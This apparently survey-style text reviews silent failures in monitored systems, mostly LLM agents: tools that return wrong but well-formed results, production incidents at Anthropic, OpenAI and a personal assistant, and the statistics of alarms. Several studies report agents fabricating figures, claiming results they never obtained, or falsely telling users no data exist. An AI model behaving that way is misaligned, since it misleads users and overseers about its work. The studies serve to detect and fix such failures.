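The method needs a list of the failed detectors. That is a fair assumption for detectors that stop transmitting, but a drifting sensor keeps transmitting and would never be listed. If a plant's monitor could identify the drifting sensor, a method like this could probably replace its readings, so detecting the drift is the harder part.

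### Few records from working plants

Most of these results come from simulators, where the researcher knows when each fault began. The 2019 study also used data from a real chemical plant, and Zhang names a real air-separation plant as a second test case. Testing a model on a plant's recorded data differs from running it in the plant, where operators respond to its alarms and conditions keep changing. Few published records count the false alarms and missed faults of learned monitors or soft sensors over months of routine plant service. Kopanitsa's study of four hospital systems in routine use has no obvious counterpart in industry.

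Ammar Khodja and colleagues, who work partly at the French energy research institute IFPEN, note that real pilot plants typically have no data labeled as faulty or healthy, which makes faults harder to detect. Plant operators also change conditions on purpose, so a monitor has to distinguish these changes from faults.

Some labels for sensor drift may already exist, because technicians calibrating an instrument often record its error before correcting it. Matching those errors with the plant's stored readings would show how far each sensor had drifted without triggering an alarm.

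## Tests and audits of LLM agents whose tools fail without an error

An LLM agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and writes a tool call that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a search tool and two filters. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model then reads the conversation again and either calls another tool or answers the user. Nothing in this loop checks whether a result is correct, so a wrong one can influence every later step.

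An alarm could check each response's status code, where 200 means success, and its format, for example that a price is a number. These checks catch a crashed service or garbled data, but they miss a wrong price in the right format. To catch such errors, the system mostly depends on the model to detect results that make little sense.

The detector in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) checks each response against rules for what the tool should return. Among faults copied from production incidents, it caught 25 of the 30 that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of the 27 that corrupted the content of plausible text. Wrong values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could track them. About two thirds of those runs still counted as successfully completed.

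### Four queries to one service

A silent tool failure is a response that is well formed and marked as a success but is wrong or incomplete. For example, in *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four nearly identical queries for vice presidents to a commercial service that searches for people by job and employer. Three of the queries specified companies with 51 to 200 employees. All four responses had the success code and no error message.

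| Job level | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | (no filter) | 160,884 |

The service recognizes only "vp" and expects a comma in the size range. The query with "vice_president" returned nothing, which looks like evidence that no such people exist. The query with a hyphen returned 160,884 records, exactly as many as the query with no size filter, so the service had ignored the range. More than four fifths of those records don't match the requested size. A careful reader may find this failure harder to notice than an empty result, because the output looks like a normal answer.

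### How SilentProbe finds failures without the right answer

The team didn't know how many records each service should return, so it compared its responses to different queries. For each filter, the team sent one query without the filter, one with a valid value and one with an altered value, such as a synonym that a language model might write. It then compared the number of results and the first five records.

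| Response to the altered value | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error message | Honest error |
| Same as with the valid value | The service understood the value |
| Empty, although the valid value returned records | Silent failure |
| Same as with no filter | Silent failure |
| Anything else | Silent failure |

Live data change between calls, so the team sent each unfiltered query twice to measure normal variation. It also excluded filters whose valid value made no difference to the results. This exclusion may hide some real failures, because a service that always ignores a filter looks the same as one where the filter happens not to change the results.

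The team scored 219 altered queries to services from 27 vendors. The results depended mainly on whether a service published its rules in the schema or only in prose. A schema is a machine-readable description of a tool's inputs, and it can list every permitted value. Excluding queries that the service handled correctly anyway, all 111 that broke a schema rule produced an explicit error. Of the 61 that broke a rule written only in prose, 44 failed silently.

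However, 110 of the 111 honest errors came from Monid, a company whose gateway passed the team's queries to the vendors. Its software checked each query against the schema and rejected invalid ones before they reached a vendor. The result shows that software can enforce a machine-readable rule, but it is little evidence of how the vendors themselves would respond to invalid queries.

The appendix records at least one silent failure for 14 of the 22 vendors it lists. Its total number of silent failures is higher than in the main results, probably because it includes tests that the team later discarded, so 14 may be too high.

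All the authors are affiliated with Monid, which has an interest in the conclusion that a gateway can catch such errors. They disclose this and have published an identifier for every call so that others can check the results. They also examined 2,501 service descriptions from an independent public directory. About 85% of the inputs had no rule that software could check, and 40% of the descriptions stated at least one rule only in prose. The live tests covered only services that cost at most two cents per call and didn't change any data, so the failure rate may differ for other services.

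### What the agents told users

The same team gave twelve language models ordinary requests in plain English. One service's description of its department filter gave "executive" as an example but didn't list the other accepted terms. In 88 attempts, no model chose an accepted term. After the team added the full list to the schema, none of 89 attempts failed.

In another test, 94 runs ended with an empty result. The agents tried a different value in only 11 of them and never found one that worked. For example, they searched for information security staff under "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service lists these people under "it". One model removed the filter and received 42.6 million records.

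In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no matching people exist, as in this answer: "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12% of runs, the agent invented a figure. Most answers included some caution, but a user who reads that the database may be incomplete still doesn't know that the query was wrong.

Li, Guo and colleagues also found a failure that their method can't detect. A car-listing service describes its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepts a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and received plausible listings. The service correctly answered a query that didn't match the user's request. Finding this kind of error requires comparing the results with the original request.

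### Information lost between a database and an agent

Agents often reach a scientific database through a wrapper, a small program written for the agent. The wrapper calls the database's API, the interface through which other programs request data, and passes on some or all of what it returns. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined where information disappears between the database and the agent. They used ToolUniverse, a platform that connects LLM agents to scientific tools.

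They manually checked 198 test cases on 15 biological databases and confirmed 91 failures.

| Where the failure began | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API | 52 | AMPSphere shows the predicted activity of antimicrobial peptides on its website, but its API omits it |
| Wrapper | 25 | The API of BV-BRC, a genome database, returns quality scores, but the wrapper removes them |
| Database, agent or undetermined | 14 | The agent misread a significance score from ChIP-Atlas, a database of gene regulation |

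In the ChIP-Atlas case, the agent received a score of 500 unaltered but treated it as a raw count. The score is actually −10 log₁₀(*q*), where *q* is an estimated false discovery rate, so 500 means that *q* is 10⁻⁵⁰.

An agent can also make a false claim because a tool's output is incomplete. For example, a search of EMDB, a database of molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 of its more than 61,000 entries. If the agent presents a capped list as complete, the user has no reason to look for the rest.

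Singh and colleagues observe that the agent generally disclosed obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that results might be truncated. They don't report how often its final answer hid a loss. The agent used a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and a stronger one might disclose more.

The team built its tests around likely problems that an LLM had found in the documentation, so the 91 failures in 198 cases are not an estimate of how often such failures occur. Many of the confirmed cases are missing features, such as an analysis that is available on a website but not through its API. A missing feature limits what the agent can do, but it misleads the user only if the agent answers as though nothing were missing.

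### From a broken calculator to current models

Early tests were simpler. In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues gave five language models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. The models often copied the wrong answer, and their accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator. With step-by-step reasoning, a warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

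The models caught an error more often when it changed more of the characters in the answer. The numerical size of the error mattered less, so the models could miss a single wrong digit even if it changed the value a lot.

Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the output of an object detector in a simulated household robot, giving them both the camera image and the detector's labels. Neither scored above 69 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, so these 2024 models were weak monitors of the detector even with access to the image.

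*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In each faulty run, one tool call failed once. For the silent fault, the tool returned correctly formatted output with a number changed by 20% to 60%, an item missing from a list, or a field replaced.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| None | 26.8% |
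| Wrong value in the right format | 58.8% |
| Renamed input, with an error message | 91.2% |
| Missing tool, with an error message | 91.2% |
| Timeout, with an error message | 91.6% |

Agents reported a problem in 58.8% of runs where the tool returned a wrong value, but they also did so in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked. Some of the reports in the first group may therefore have had nothing to do with the wrong value. If unrelated reports were equally common in both groups, the agents noticed about 44% of the wrong values.

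The three models with extended reasoning noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than ordinary versions from the same families, although the gap was clear in only one family. Asking the agent to check every result didn't help either. The two models given this instruction detected about 60% of wrong values with or without it. Kraishan suggests that the warning worked better in *Tools Fail* because those models had to judge only one result and were not in the middle of a longer task.

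Wrong values had little effect on the final state of files, bookings and other records. However, a wrong value that the agent only reads can change what it tells the user without changing any record, and a test that checks only the final state would miss this harm.

The models Kraishan tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are small or no longer current, but stronger models also fail. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), without protection, three frontier models gave wrong answers in 70.2% of cases with a silent fault, compared with 74.0% for seven open models. The agents tended to give a number even when the data didn't support one, and explicitly allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" made wrong answers much rarer.

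*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a lower rate for a narrower kind of error. In 6% to 26% of runs with a fault, the agent ended by confidently stating a result it had never obtained. The agent made this error when it first read the faulty data and accepted it, before it retried anything or lost track of its goal. In both studies the researchers introduced the faults themselves, so these rates don't measure how often users receive such answers.

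### Why the ability to check again is often unused

An agent can repeat a query, remove a filter or call a different tool, whereas a camera with a dirty lens takes its next picture through the same dirt. In the people-search example, repeating the query without the department filter would have shown that the database was not empty.

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use these options. They took nine e-commerce workflows from an internal industrial platform and recorded what each tool returned. They then stopped each workflow partway through and replaced one result with a plausible but wrong value. In one illustration, a user who mainly watches local football gets the label "blockchain" because one video mentioned digital fan tokens. An agent continued from that point and could call the tools again.

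Each of the 167 cases also had a version with the correct value and one with an explicit error, so the researchers could compare all agents at the same point in the same task. Across ten recent models, wrong values cut task success to roughly half its level with correct values, and explicit errors reduced it less.

The agents often didn't recognize that the value might be wrong. When they did, they didn't always request it again, and some that got the correct value didn't use it in the final answer. Adding a checker made agents notice the problem and repeat the request more often, but it improved task success only slightly. Measuring only whether an agent notices a fault would therefore overstate how well it recovers.

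Checking again doesn't always help, because a service that doesn't recognize "engineering" will return nothing however many times the agent asks. RITE left out outdated values because the agent would have no dated evidence that a value was old. In such cases, the agent needs a second source that doesn't share the same error. Verifying every result could take about twice as many calls, which adds time and expense.

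### Truncated outputs, long contexts and dropped steps

An agent can also receive correct but incomplete data. Software often truncates long tool outputs to fit the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied this in *APEX-SWE*, in 100 tasks where a model had to find and fix a software bug using system logs. Each log had 500 to 1,000 lines of normal activity and only 10 to 20 lines related to the bug, so truncation could easily remove all the useful lines.

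In one task, DeepSeek V3.2 made a single broad query that returned 16,515 characters and a warning that the output was truncated. It ignored the warning and changed the code based on incomplete data. Claude Opus 4.5 began with a query that returned 15,729 characters, but kept narrowing it until the output was only 264 characters, and found the relevant error.

Ignored truncation warnings made up 15% of the signs of failure that reviewers identified in these tasks, not 15% of all tasks. The models are no longer the strongest available. These cases weren't fully silent, because the tool gave a warning, but as with Tesla's quieter "FSD Degraded" message, a warning helps only if the recipient acts on it.

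Incomplete results can also come from the agent's own code. In another task, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote a script that reported three products with low stock when there were six. The script sent its alert email and passed five of seven tests. According to Kottamasu and colleagues, the error occurred because the model never compared its output with the actual stock.

A long context can cause problems even when nothing is missing from it, as in Şenol's bookkeeping conversations. Singh and colleagues found single tool responses nearly as large as the agent's context window, but did not confirm that these caused any failures.

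*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) compared three ways of handling unavailable tools in 19 simulated scenarios. A fixed workflow with hand-written backup rules handled single failures well, but in three scenarios it finished without reporting that a step was missing. In one, it refunded a customer but sent no notification because email and text messaging were both down. Both failures were visible, but the workflow had no rule for them happening together and treated the task as complete.

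An agent that consulted a language model after every step had no silent failures but needed 123 model calls across the scenarios. Bholani's own system, which automatically searches for another route when a tool fails, also had none and needed only nine calls. However, Bholani used simulated tools and a script in place of the language model, so the comparison shows how the designs work when the model responds correctly to every error. It did not include tools that return wrong data.

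### Networks with degraded agents

In a network of agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a degraded agent can act like a faulty tool. *MeshHeal* presents a method in which agents score one another's work from 0 to 1. The researchers tested it in six-agent networks by replacing the language model in two of the agents with a much weaker one. The degraded agents still answered every message in the correct format.

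Scores vary with the difficulty of the task, so the method compares each agent with healthy neighbors that do similar work. An agent's shortfall is the neighbors' average score minus its own. The method averages the last eight shortfalls and calculates

*z* = (average shortfall − *m*) / max(*d*, 0.10)

Here *m* is the median shortfall among healthy neighbors and *d* measures how much their shortfalls vary. If *z* reaches 1.2, two other agents must review everything the agent produces. If *z* reaches 2 on two consecutive updates, the network stops giving the agent ordinary work.

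In one check, healthy agents scored 0.89 on average and degraded ones 0.08. If *m* is 0 and *d* is at most 0.10, this gives a *z* of about 8, far above the cutoff. With the same values, an agent whose scores fell by 0.1 would have a *z* of only 1 and would keep running without being flagged. Peer comparison therefore still misses some mild degradation.

The network took about 8 tasks on average to isolate one degraded agent and 12 to isolate the other. In the meantime, reviewers could replace poor outputs before other agents used them. On three sets of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge questions, accuracy with two degraded agents was 83.9%, compared with 80.7% for the best alternative method. A system called AutoGen reached only 42.4%, partly because one of the degraded agents managed every task. The harm depends on where the degradation occurs, as it does with dirt on a lens.

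The researchers also tested simpler alarms with other pairs of models. With one pair, a fixed cutoff on the scores wrongly isolated all four healthy agents, and CUSUM, the running-total method, wrongly isolated two. With another pair, CUSUM missed one of the two degraded agents. Peer comparison made no errors with either pair. CUSUM assumes that the score distributions are known, which is hard to meet because review scores vary with the task and the model.

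Peer comparison depends on having healthy peers. If every agent uses the same language model and an update makes that model worse, all their scores may fall together and no agent will stand out. The reviewers would also use the degraded model, so the scores they give might not fall at all.

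## Production records of LLM agents and services that got worse unnoticed

In most of those tests, researchers introduced the faults or searched for them. Records from systems in daily use show how long an unplanned failure can last and who eventually notices it.

### Eight weeks of one assistant system

Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant on a single Mac. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which collect online material, have language models summarize it and send the result to a messaging app. By June 2026, the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. Between April 9 and June 2, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while the automated indicators looked normal. The table groups them by how the error escaped notice.

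| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating environment | 1 | A standard Mac tool stopped at a malformed character, which disabled a monitoring script for 7 days |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A provider's free quota ran out, but the alert said only "502: Bad Gateway" |
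| Fabrication | 4 | A language model turned error messages into industry news |
| Skipped steps and blocked diagnostics | 8 | Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days |

The failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. One 13-hour failure began when the assistant saved a note under a file name that the software reserved for a control file. This switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a short code, which the messaging gateway deleted before delivery. The user received nothing, although each component worked as designed.

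In the 60-day case, the Mac's security settings blocked both the backup job and the tools Wu used to diagnose it. The blocked tools returned nothing, and the diagnostic software recorded this as normal.

A person reading the output noticed about 70% of the failures, for instance because a digest looked shallow. Unit tests caught almost none, partly by definition, since a bug that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. For months, 67 of the checks ran no code and passed every time. Wu found this by breaking a rule on purpose and seeing no alarm.

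Wu later reviewed the first 15 incidents. The checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, but the checks Wu added afterward would at least partly prevent 13 of them from recurring.

### Errors that become fluent content

Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for a failure in which the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. The industry news in the table came about in four steps:

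1. A malformed character in text from the web caused a job to send an incomplete request to a language model.
2. The request failed with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function wrote this message to the channel that the job used for its findings, so the message was saved as a finding.
4. A second model call, which had to look for themes in the findings, produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

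The most important repair was to send log messages to a separate channel, which took a single operator in the code.

In a gray failure, users experience the problem that the health checks miss, but here the user gets what looks like a normal result. In another incident, the software had stored a system alert in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model answered with made-up instructions for changing the Mac's security settings.

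### A pre-registered test of a detector

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an attempt to automate the work of the reader who noticed these failures. The detector first applied five fixed rules, such as a search for error codes in text meant for the user. If a rule matched, a language model judged the text and had to quote its evidence word for word. Wu pre-registered the test, fixing how the data would be interpreted before looking at the data.

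In an offline test, the fixed rules caught all six known fabrications and flagged none of four sound texts, but they missed all four fabrications of a new kind, such as an invented conference acceptance. Wu had derived the rules from the known cases, so catching those cases mainly shows that the rules can catch repeats. Four sound texts are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a detector that wrongly flagged half of all sound texts would still have a 1 in 16 chance of flagging none of the four.

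The detector raised a false alarm on its first run in the live system because about ten sources legitimately repeated a star-rating field. After Wu corrected the rule, the detector raised no alarms during a 26-day trial or during 12 days in which alarms would have affected quality scores and alerted Wu. Because there were no alarms to judge, Wu reports the live precision as undefined.

The live system continued to raise no alarms into October. During that time, Wu noticed that a nightly summary contained an invented credibility label and overrated a social-media source. None of the five rules covered this, so Wu added a sixth. The case fell outside the registered test period, but the detector had missed a live error of the kind it was meant to catch.

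Using the detector more widely would not catch every incident, because 16 of 24 in an enlarged collection left no misleading text to read. The detector itself also had ten silent failures by the end of the study. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete document and reported it as cut off.

### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Large commercial services have had similar problems. In August and September 2025, three bugs degraded answers from Anthropic's Claude language models. Sam McAllister describes the bugs in the company's report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

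| Bug | Active | Share affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 to September 4 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% at the peak | Corrected the routing |
| Wrong characters appeared in answers, such as Thai in English text | August 25 to September 2 | No figure | Reversed the change and added a test for such characters |
| Software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | From August 25 or 26 to September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | No figure | Replaced an approximate calculation with an exact one |

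The routing bug affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

The routing bug began on August 5, but complaints did not spike until August 29, when a routine load balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers. Detection took more than three weeks, and the fix came six days later. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that internal checks initially missed the problems, which Anthropic identified only after numerous user reports. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), also credits users with helping to isolate the bugs.

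A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related error had hidden the third bug, a deeper fault in the calculation. They exposed it in August 2025 when they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause of the error.

Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production servers. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

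### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, Claude Code got worse for different reasons. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the software around the model.

| Change | Active | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default, which most did |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
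| An instruction told the model to be brief | April 16 to 20 | Users of three recent models |

Anthropic does not report what share of traffic any of these changes affected. The first was a deliberate trade-off, since internal tests had shown that medium effort slightly lowered quality but made waits much shorter. Anthropic announced the change in the product and reversed it after users said they preferred the higher setting.

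The second change was meant to save computation by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had chosen its approach. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and staff took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

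Users again noticed the problem first. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March but initially could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Rentier Digital reports that a director at the chip company AMD published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions on April 2, three weeks before Anthropic's explanation.

Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline from the brevity instruction. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, found that two models scored 3% lower on one of them, and removed the instruction. It now tests every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on a broad set of evaluations for each model. It also plans slower rollouts for changes that could reduce quality, and wants more of its staff to use the same version as customers.

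### Why average scores missed the damage

If a fault affects a share *f* of requests and lowers accuracy on those by *d*, overall accuracy falls by only *f* × *d*. If misrouted requests were 10 percentage points less accurate, for example, average accuracy would have fallen by 0.08 points in the first weeks of the routing bug and by 1.6 points at its peak. A user whose messages kept going to the wrong server would still have had the full 10-point loss.

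An evaluation also has to include the conditions that trigger the fault. No number of short, uninterrupted tasks would have triggered the deletion bug.

Models can also recover from isolated mistakes, which Anthropic believes is partly why its evaluations missed the 2025 bugs (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). If a stray Thai character breaks a program, a coding agent may see the error message and correct the line. The task then counts as solved, although the user has waited longer and seen a strange mistake. Accuracy can also stay steady while other qualities decline. In a study of agents cited by Bajaj, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5.

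Overlapping faults made the complaints hard to interpret. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of a "confusing mix of reports that didn’t point to any single cause". In 2026, one user might have gotten worse output because of the lower effort setting and another because of the deletion bug, while a third had neither problem.

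OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that the company investigated public complaints about its coding agent, Codex, even though its main product metrics showed no immediate sign of trouble. The company found several smaller causes rather than a single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made answers switch languages affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

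### How many test items a 3-point drop requires

A small drop can also be mistaken for chance. The best way to check is to give the old and new versions the same test items and count those whose score changes. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give a formula for the chance that such a test detects a drop. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, it implies

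*N* = *p* × (1.645 + 0.842)² / *δ*²

Here *N* is the number of items, *δ* is the drop in accuracy, and *p* is the flip rate, the share of items that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For a 3-point drop, *δ* is 0.03.

| Method | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Same items, 3% flip rate (every change is a loss) | About 210 |
| Same items, 5% flip rate | About 340 |
| Same items, 10% flip rate | About 690 |
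| Same items, 20% flip rate | About 1,370 |
| Different items for each version, accuracy near 50% | About 3,430 per version |

Some items' scores change between runs even when nothing is wrong. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with identical settings, 1.3% of scores changed because of small numerical differences. Scores may vary much more for a coding agent that takes many steps.

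In the table, reusing the same items reduces the number of items needed by a factor of five when the flip rate is 10%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a smaller median reduction, by a factor of 2.15, across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard.

Many tests are well below these sizes. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a 60-task comparison would detect a true 5-point change only about 8% of the time. An outside tracker of Claude Code runs 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, its daily score has to change by about 13.8 points for the change to count as significant, while a score from 1,400 tasks has to change by 2.3 points. Running 1,400 tasks takes the tracker four weeks, and the brevity instruction was active for four days.

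A large company can easily run 700 items, so noise alone does not explain why Anthropic missed a 3-point drop. Its first set of evaluations apparently didn't measure the abilities that the instruction harmed. But faults that affect few requests can require an impractical number of items to detect. At a 10% flip rate, detecting the assumed average drop of 0.08 points from the early routing bug would take nearly a million items. Directly testing the servers that received misrouted requests would take only about 125, even at a 20% flip rate, because the drop there would be the full 10 points.

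### Whether silent failures are sums of small deviations

Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, offers a general explanation of such failures. Liu argues that no silent failure is instant and that each one is a sum:

observable error = *δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + … + *δ*ₙ

Each deviation *δ* is too small to trigger an alarm. Liu's "Entropy Principle" adds that disorder in an agent system grows exponentially with the number of interaction rounds *t*:

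*S*(*t*) = *S*₀ *e*^(*αt*)

*S* combines lost information, task errors and inconsistency between sessions. Liu estimates *α* at 0.0046, so disorder would double about every 150 rounds.

Some of the production failures accumulated over a session. Claude Code's deletion bug removed more reasoning with each turn. OpenAI found that Codex got worse as it repeatedly replaced a long conversation with a summary. In these cases, checking each turn separately could reveal little wrong even as the whole session got worse.

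Other failures have a single cause with an immediate effect, such as a request sent to the wrong server or the badly named file that silenced Wu's assistant. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors in software that runs language models. The largest group, 30.6%, came from faults in the software's own logic, and another 25.5% came from errors in defining or configuring the model. These are mostly separate bugs that engineers can repair, which conflicts with Liu's claim that silent failures are not implementation defects. Even the deletion bug had a single cause, though its effects accumulated.

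The sum also assumes that errors stay in the system. Suppose an agent adds one unit of error per round and an alarm sounds at 10 units. Without correction, the alarm sounds after ten rounds. If the agent also removes 20% of the existing error each round, the total levels off at 5 units and the alarm never sounds. Self-correction therefore limits the error, but it can leave a harmful amount permanently below the threshold.

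Liu reports that disorder never fell on its own in unprotected trials, whereas Anthropic says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The reports may differ because recovery depends on whether the agent can see the error. A program that fails to run gives the agent a reason to fix it, but a fabricated digest may not.

The exponential law also can't hold indefinitely, because *S* can't exceed 1 by definition. Growth slowed in Liu's own measurements of data passing through a chain of steps. The share of inconsistent data was 12.6% at two steps, 48.2% at five and 76.5% at ten, close to what would result if each step lost 15% of the remaining consistency. Liu also gives a second value of *α* for unprotected systems, 0.040, which implies doubling every 17 rounds instead of every 150.

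### What the records leave out

Like other field records, these leave out failures that nobody has found yet. In September 2026, Wu discovered that two jobs had saved 327 meaningless notes over about five months while reporting success, and that other jobs had used them in reviews and summaries. The fault probably began during the original eight-week study, which does not include it. That study's 60-day maximum is therefore the longest silence Wu had found at the time, and longer ones were possible.

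A focused investigation can also miss a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, outside user johnzfitch's own account, dates one Codex fault to a release on October 1, 2025. OpenAI published its investigation on October 31, but johnzfitch did not report the fault until January 8, 2026.

Public bug reports have the same bias. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of failures in LLM services, argues that silent failures are underrepresented in such reports because most operators have no way to notice them.

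Much of the detail comes from two operators. Both of Wu's papers cover the same assistant, and Wu and an AI collaborator classified the incidents without an independent reviewer. Wu acknowledges that the 70% share may reflect an unusually attentive user. Anthropic and OpenAI each investigated their own service and chose which figures to publish.

Users noticed these failures before the companies' tests detected them, but nobody has published how many similar complaints had no fault behind them. People may complain that a model has become worse when it hasn't changed, and companies usually write a postmortem only if they find a fault.

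## Evidence on where and how to set alarm thresholds

Most of the alarms described so far use a conventional threshold, such as three standard deviations or the level that 95% of clean images pass. These conventions don't account for how often degradation occurs or how harmful false alarms and missed detections are.

### The cheapest threshold

Suppose a monitor takes one reading *x* in each period. Let *h* and *d* be the shares of healthy and degraded periods, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed detection. If *p*(*x*) is the likelihood of the reading in a healthy period and *q*(*x*) its likelihood in a degraded one, the chances of the two states given *x* are proportional to *h* × *p*(*x*) and *d* × *q*(*x*). Sounding the alarm costs *F* if the period is healthy, and staying silent costs *M* if it is degraded. The alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

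*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) > (*h* × *F*) / (*d* × *M*)

For example, suppose that 2% of periods are degraded, a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and degradation shifts a Gaussian reading up by one standard deviation. The threshold for the likelihood ratio is then 0.98 / (0.02 × 50), or 0.98, and a reading's ratio exceeds it once the reading is 0.48 standard deviations above the healthy mean. This is the best possible rule for single readings, but it raises an alarm in about 32% of healthy periods and misses 30% of degraded ones, and only about one alarm in 23 is real.

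Averaging nine independent readings cuts the noise to a third and lowers both error rates to about 7%. If never raising an alarm gives a loss of 100 units, the single-reading rule gives 61 and the nine-reading rule 13. These figures leave out losses from delay. With hourly readings, the average doesn't reach full sensitivity until nine hours after the change.

The result depends heavily on *d*. If only 0.2% of periods are degraded, the optimal single-reading cutoff rises to 2.8 standard deviations and misses 96% of degraded periods. Silent degradation makes *d* especially hard to estimate, because a team that counts only the failures it noticed will underestimate *d* and set the cutoff too high.

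### Lead time of a camera-health score

Aher's camera-health score combines the estimated severities of twelve kinds of degradation and triggers a warning when it falls below 0.8. The table shows how much further the severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, had to rise after the warning before the object detector's average precision fell by 20%.

| Degradation | Lead of the warning |
|---|---|
| Compression | 0.90 |
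| Snow | 0.70 |
| Fog | 0.50 |
| Blocked lens | 0.50 |
| Rain | 0.30 |
| Low light | 0.30 |
| Motion blur | 0.10 |
| Defocus, glare, vignetting, sensor noise, exposure shift | Warned, but the detector never reached the failure point |

If dirt built up steadily from nothing to the maximum over ten weeks, a lead of 0.5 would give the driver five weeks to clean the lens. Motion blur can appear from one frame to the next, so a lead of 0.1 may give no time. A simpler monitor, which was not trained on degraded images, measured how far an image's features lay from those of clean images. Its average lead was 0.19, compared with 0.47 for the health score.

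Aher also tried cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.9. The average lead was 0.44 at 0.7 and 0.47 at both 0.8 and 0.9, and all three cutoffs triggered a warning for all twelve kinds of degradation. Aher takes this as evidence that the early warning doesn't depend on a hand-picked cutoff. But it also suggests that the cutoff gives an engineer little control over the alarm. Severity rose in steps of 0.1, and the warnings at 0.8 probably already came at or near the first step, so a stricter cutoff could hardly make them earlier.

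There is no figure for how often a clean image scores below 0.8, so nobody can work out how many false alarms come with the lead time. The score's average error was 0.064, so some clean images could fall below 0.9, and perhaps a few below 0.8. Aher notes that excessive false warnings can erode drivers' trust and recommends calibrating the cutoff for each vehicle.

### Levels based on accuracy

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, based their alarm levels on the accuracy of the model they monitored, which read speed-limit signs and was 98% accurate on clean images. They measured its accuracy under 25 combinations of haze and blur.

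| Accuracy of the sign reader | Response | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Normal driving | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limited top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Hand over to a person or stop | 3 |

A second network then learned to tell from a single image which level applied, and it was right 92% of the time. This design doesn't raise an alarm for haze that the sign reader can handle. The 92% is probably an overestimate, because versions of the same signs appeared in both the training and the test data. The levels were also only examples, and under them a sign reader that is wrong 30% of the time would still count as normal, which few manufacturers would accept.

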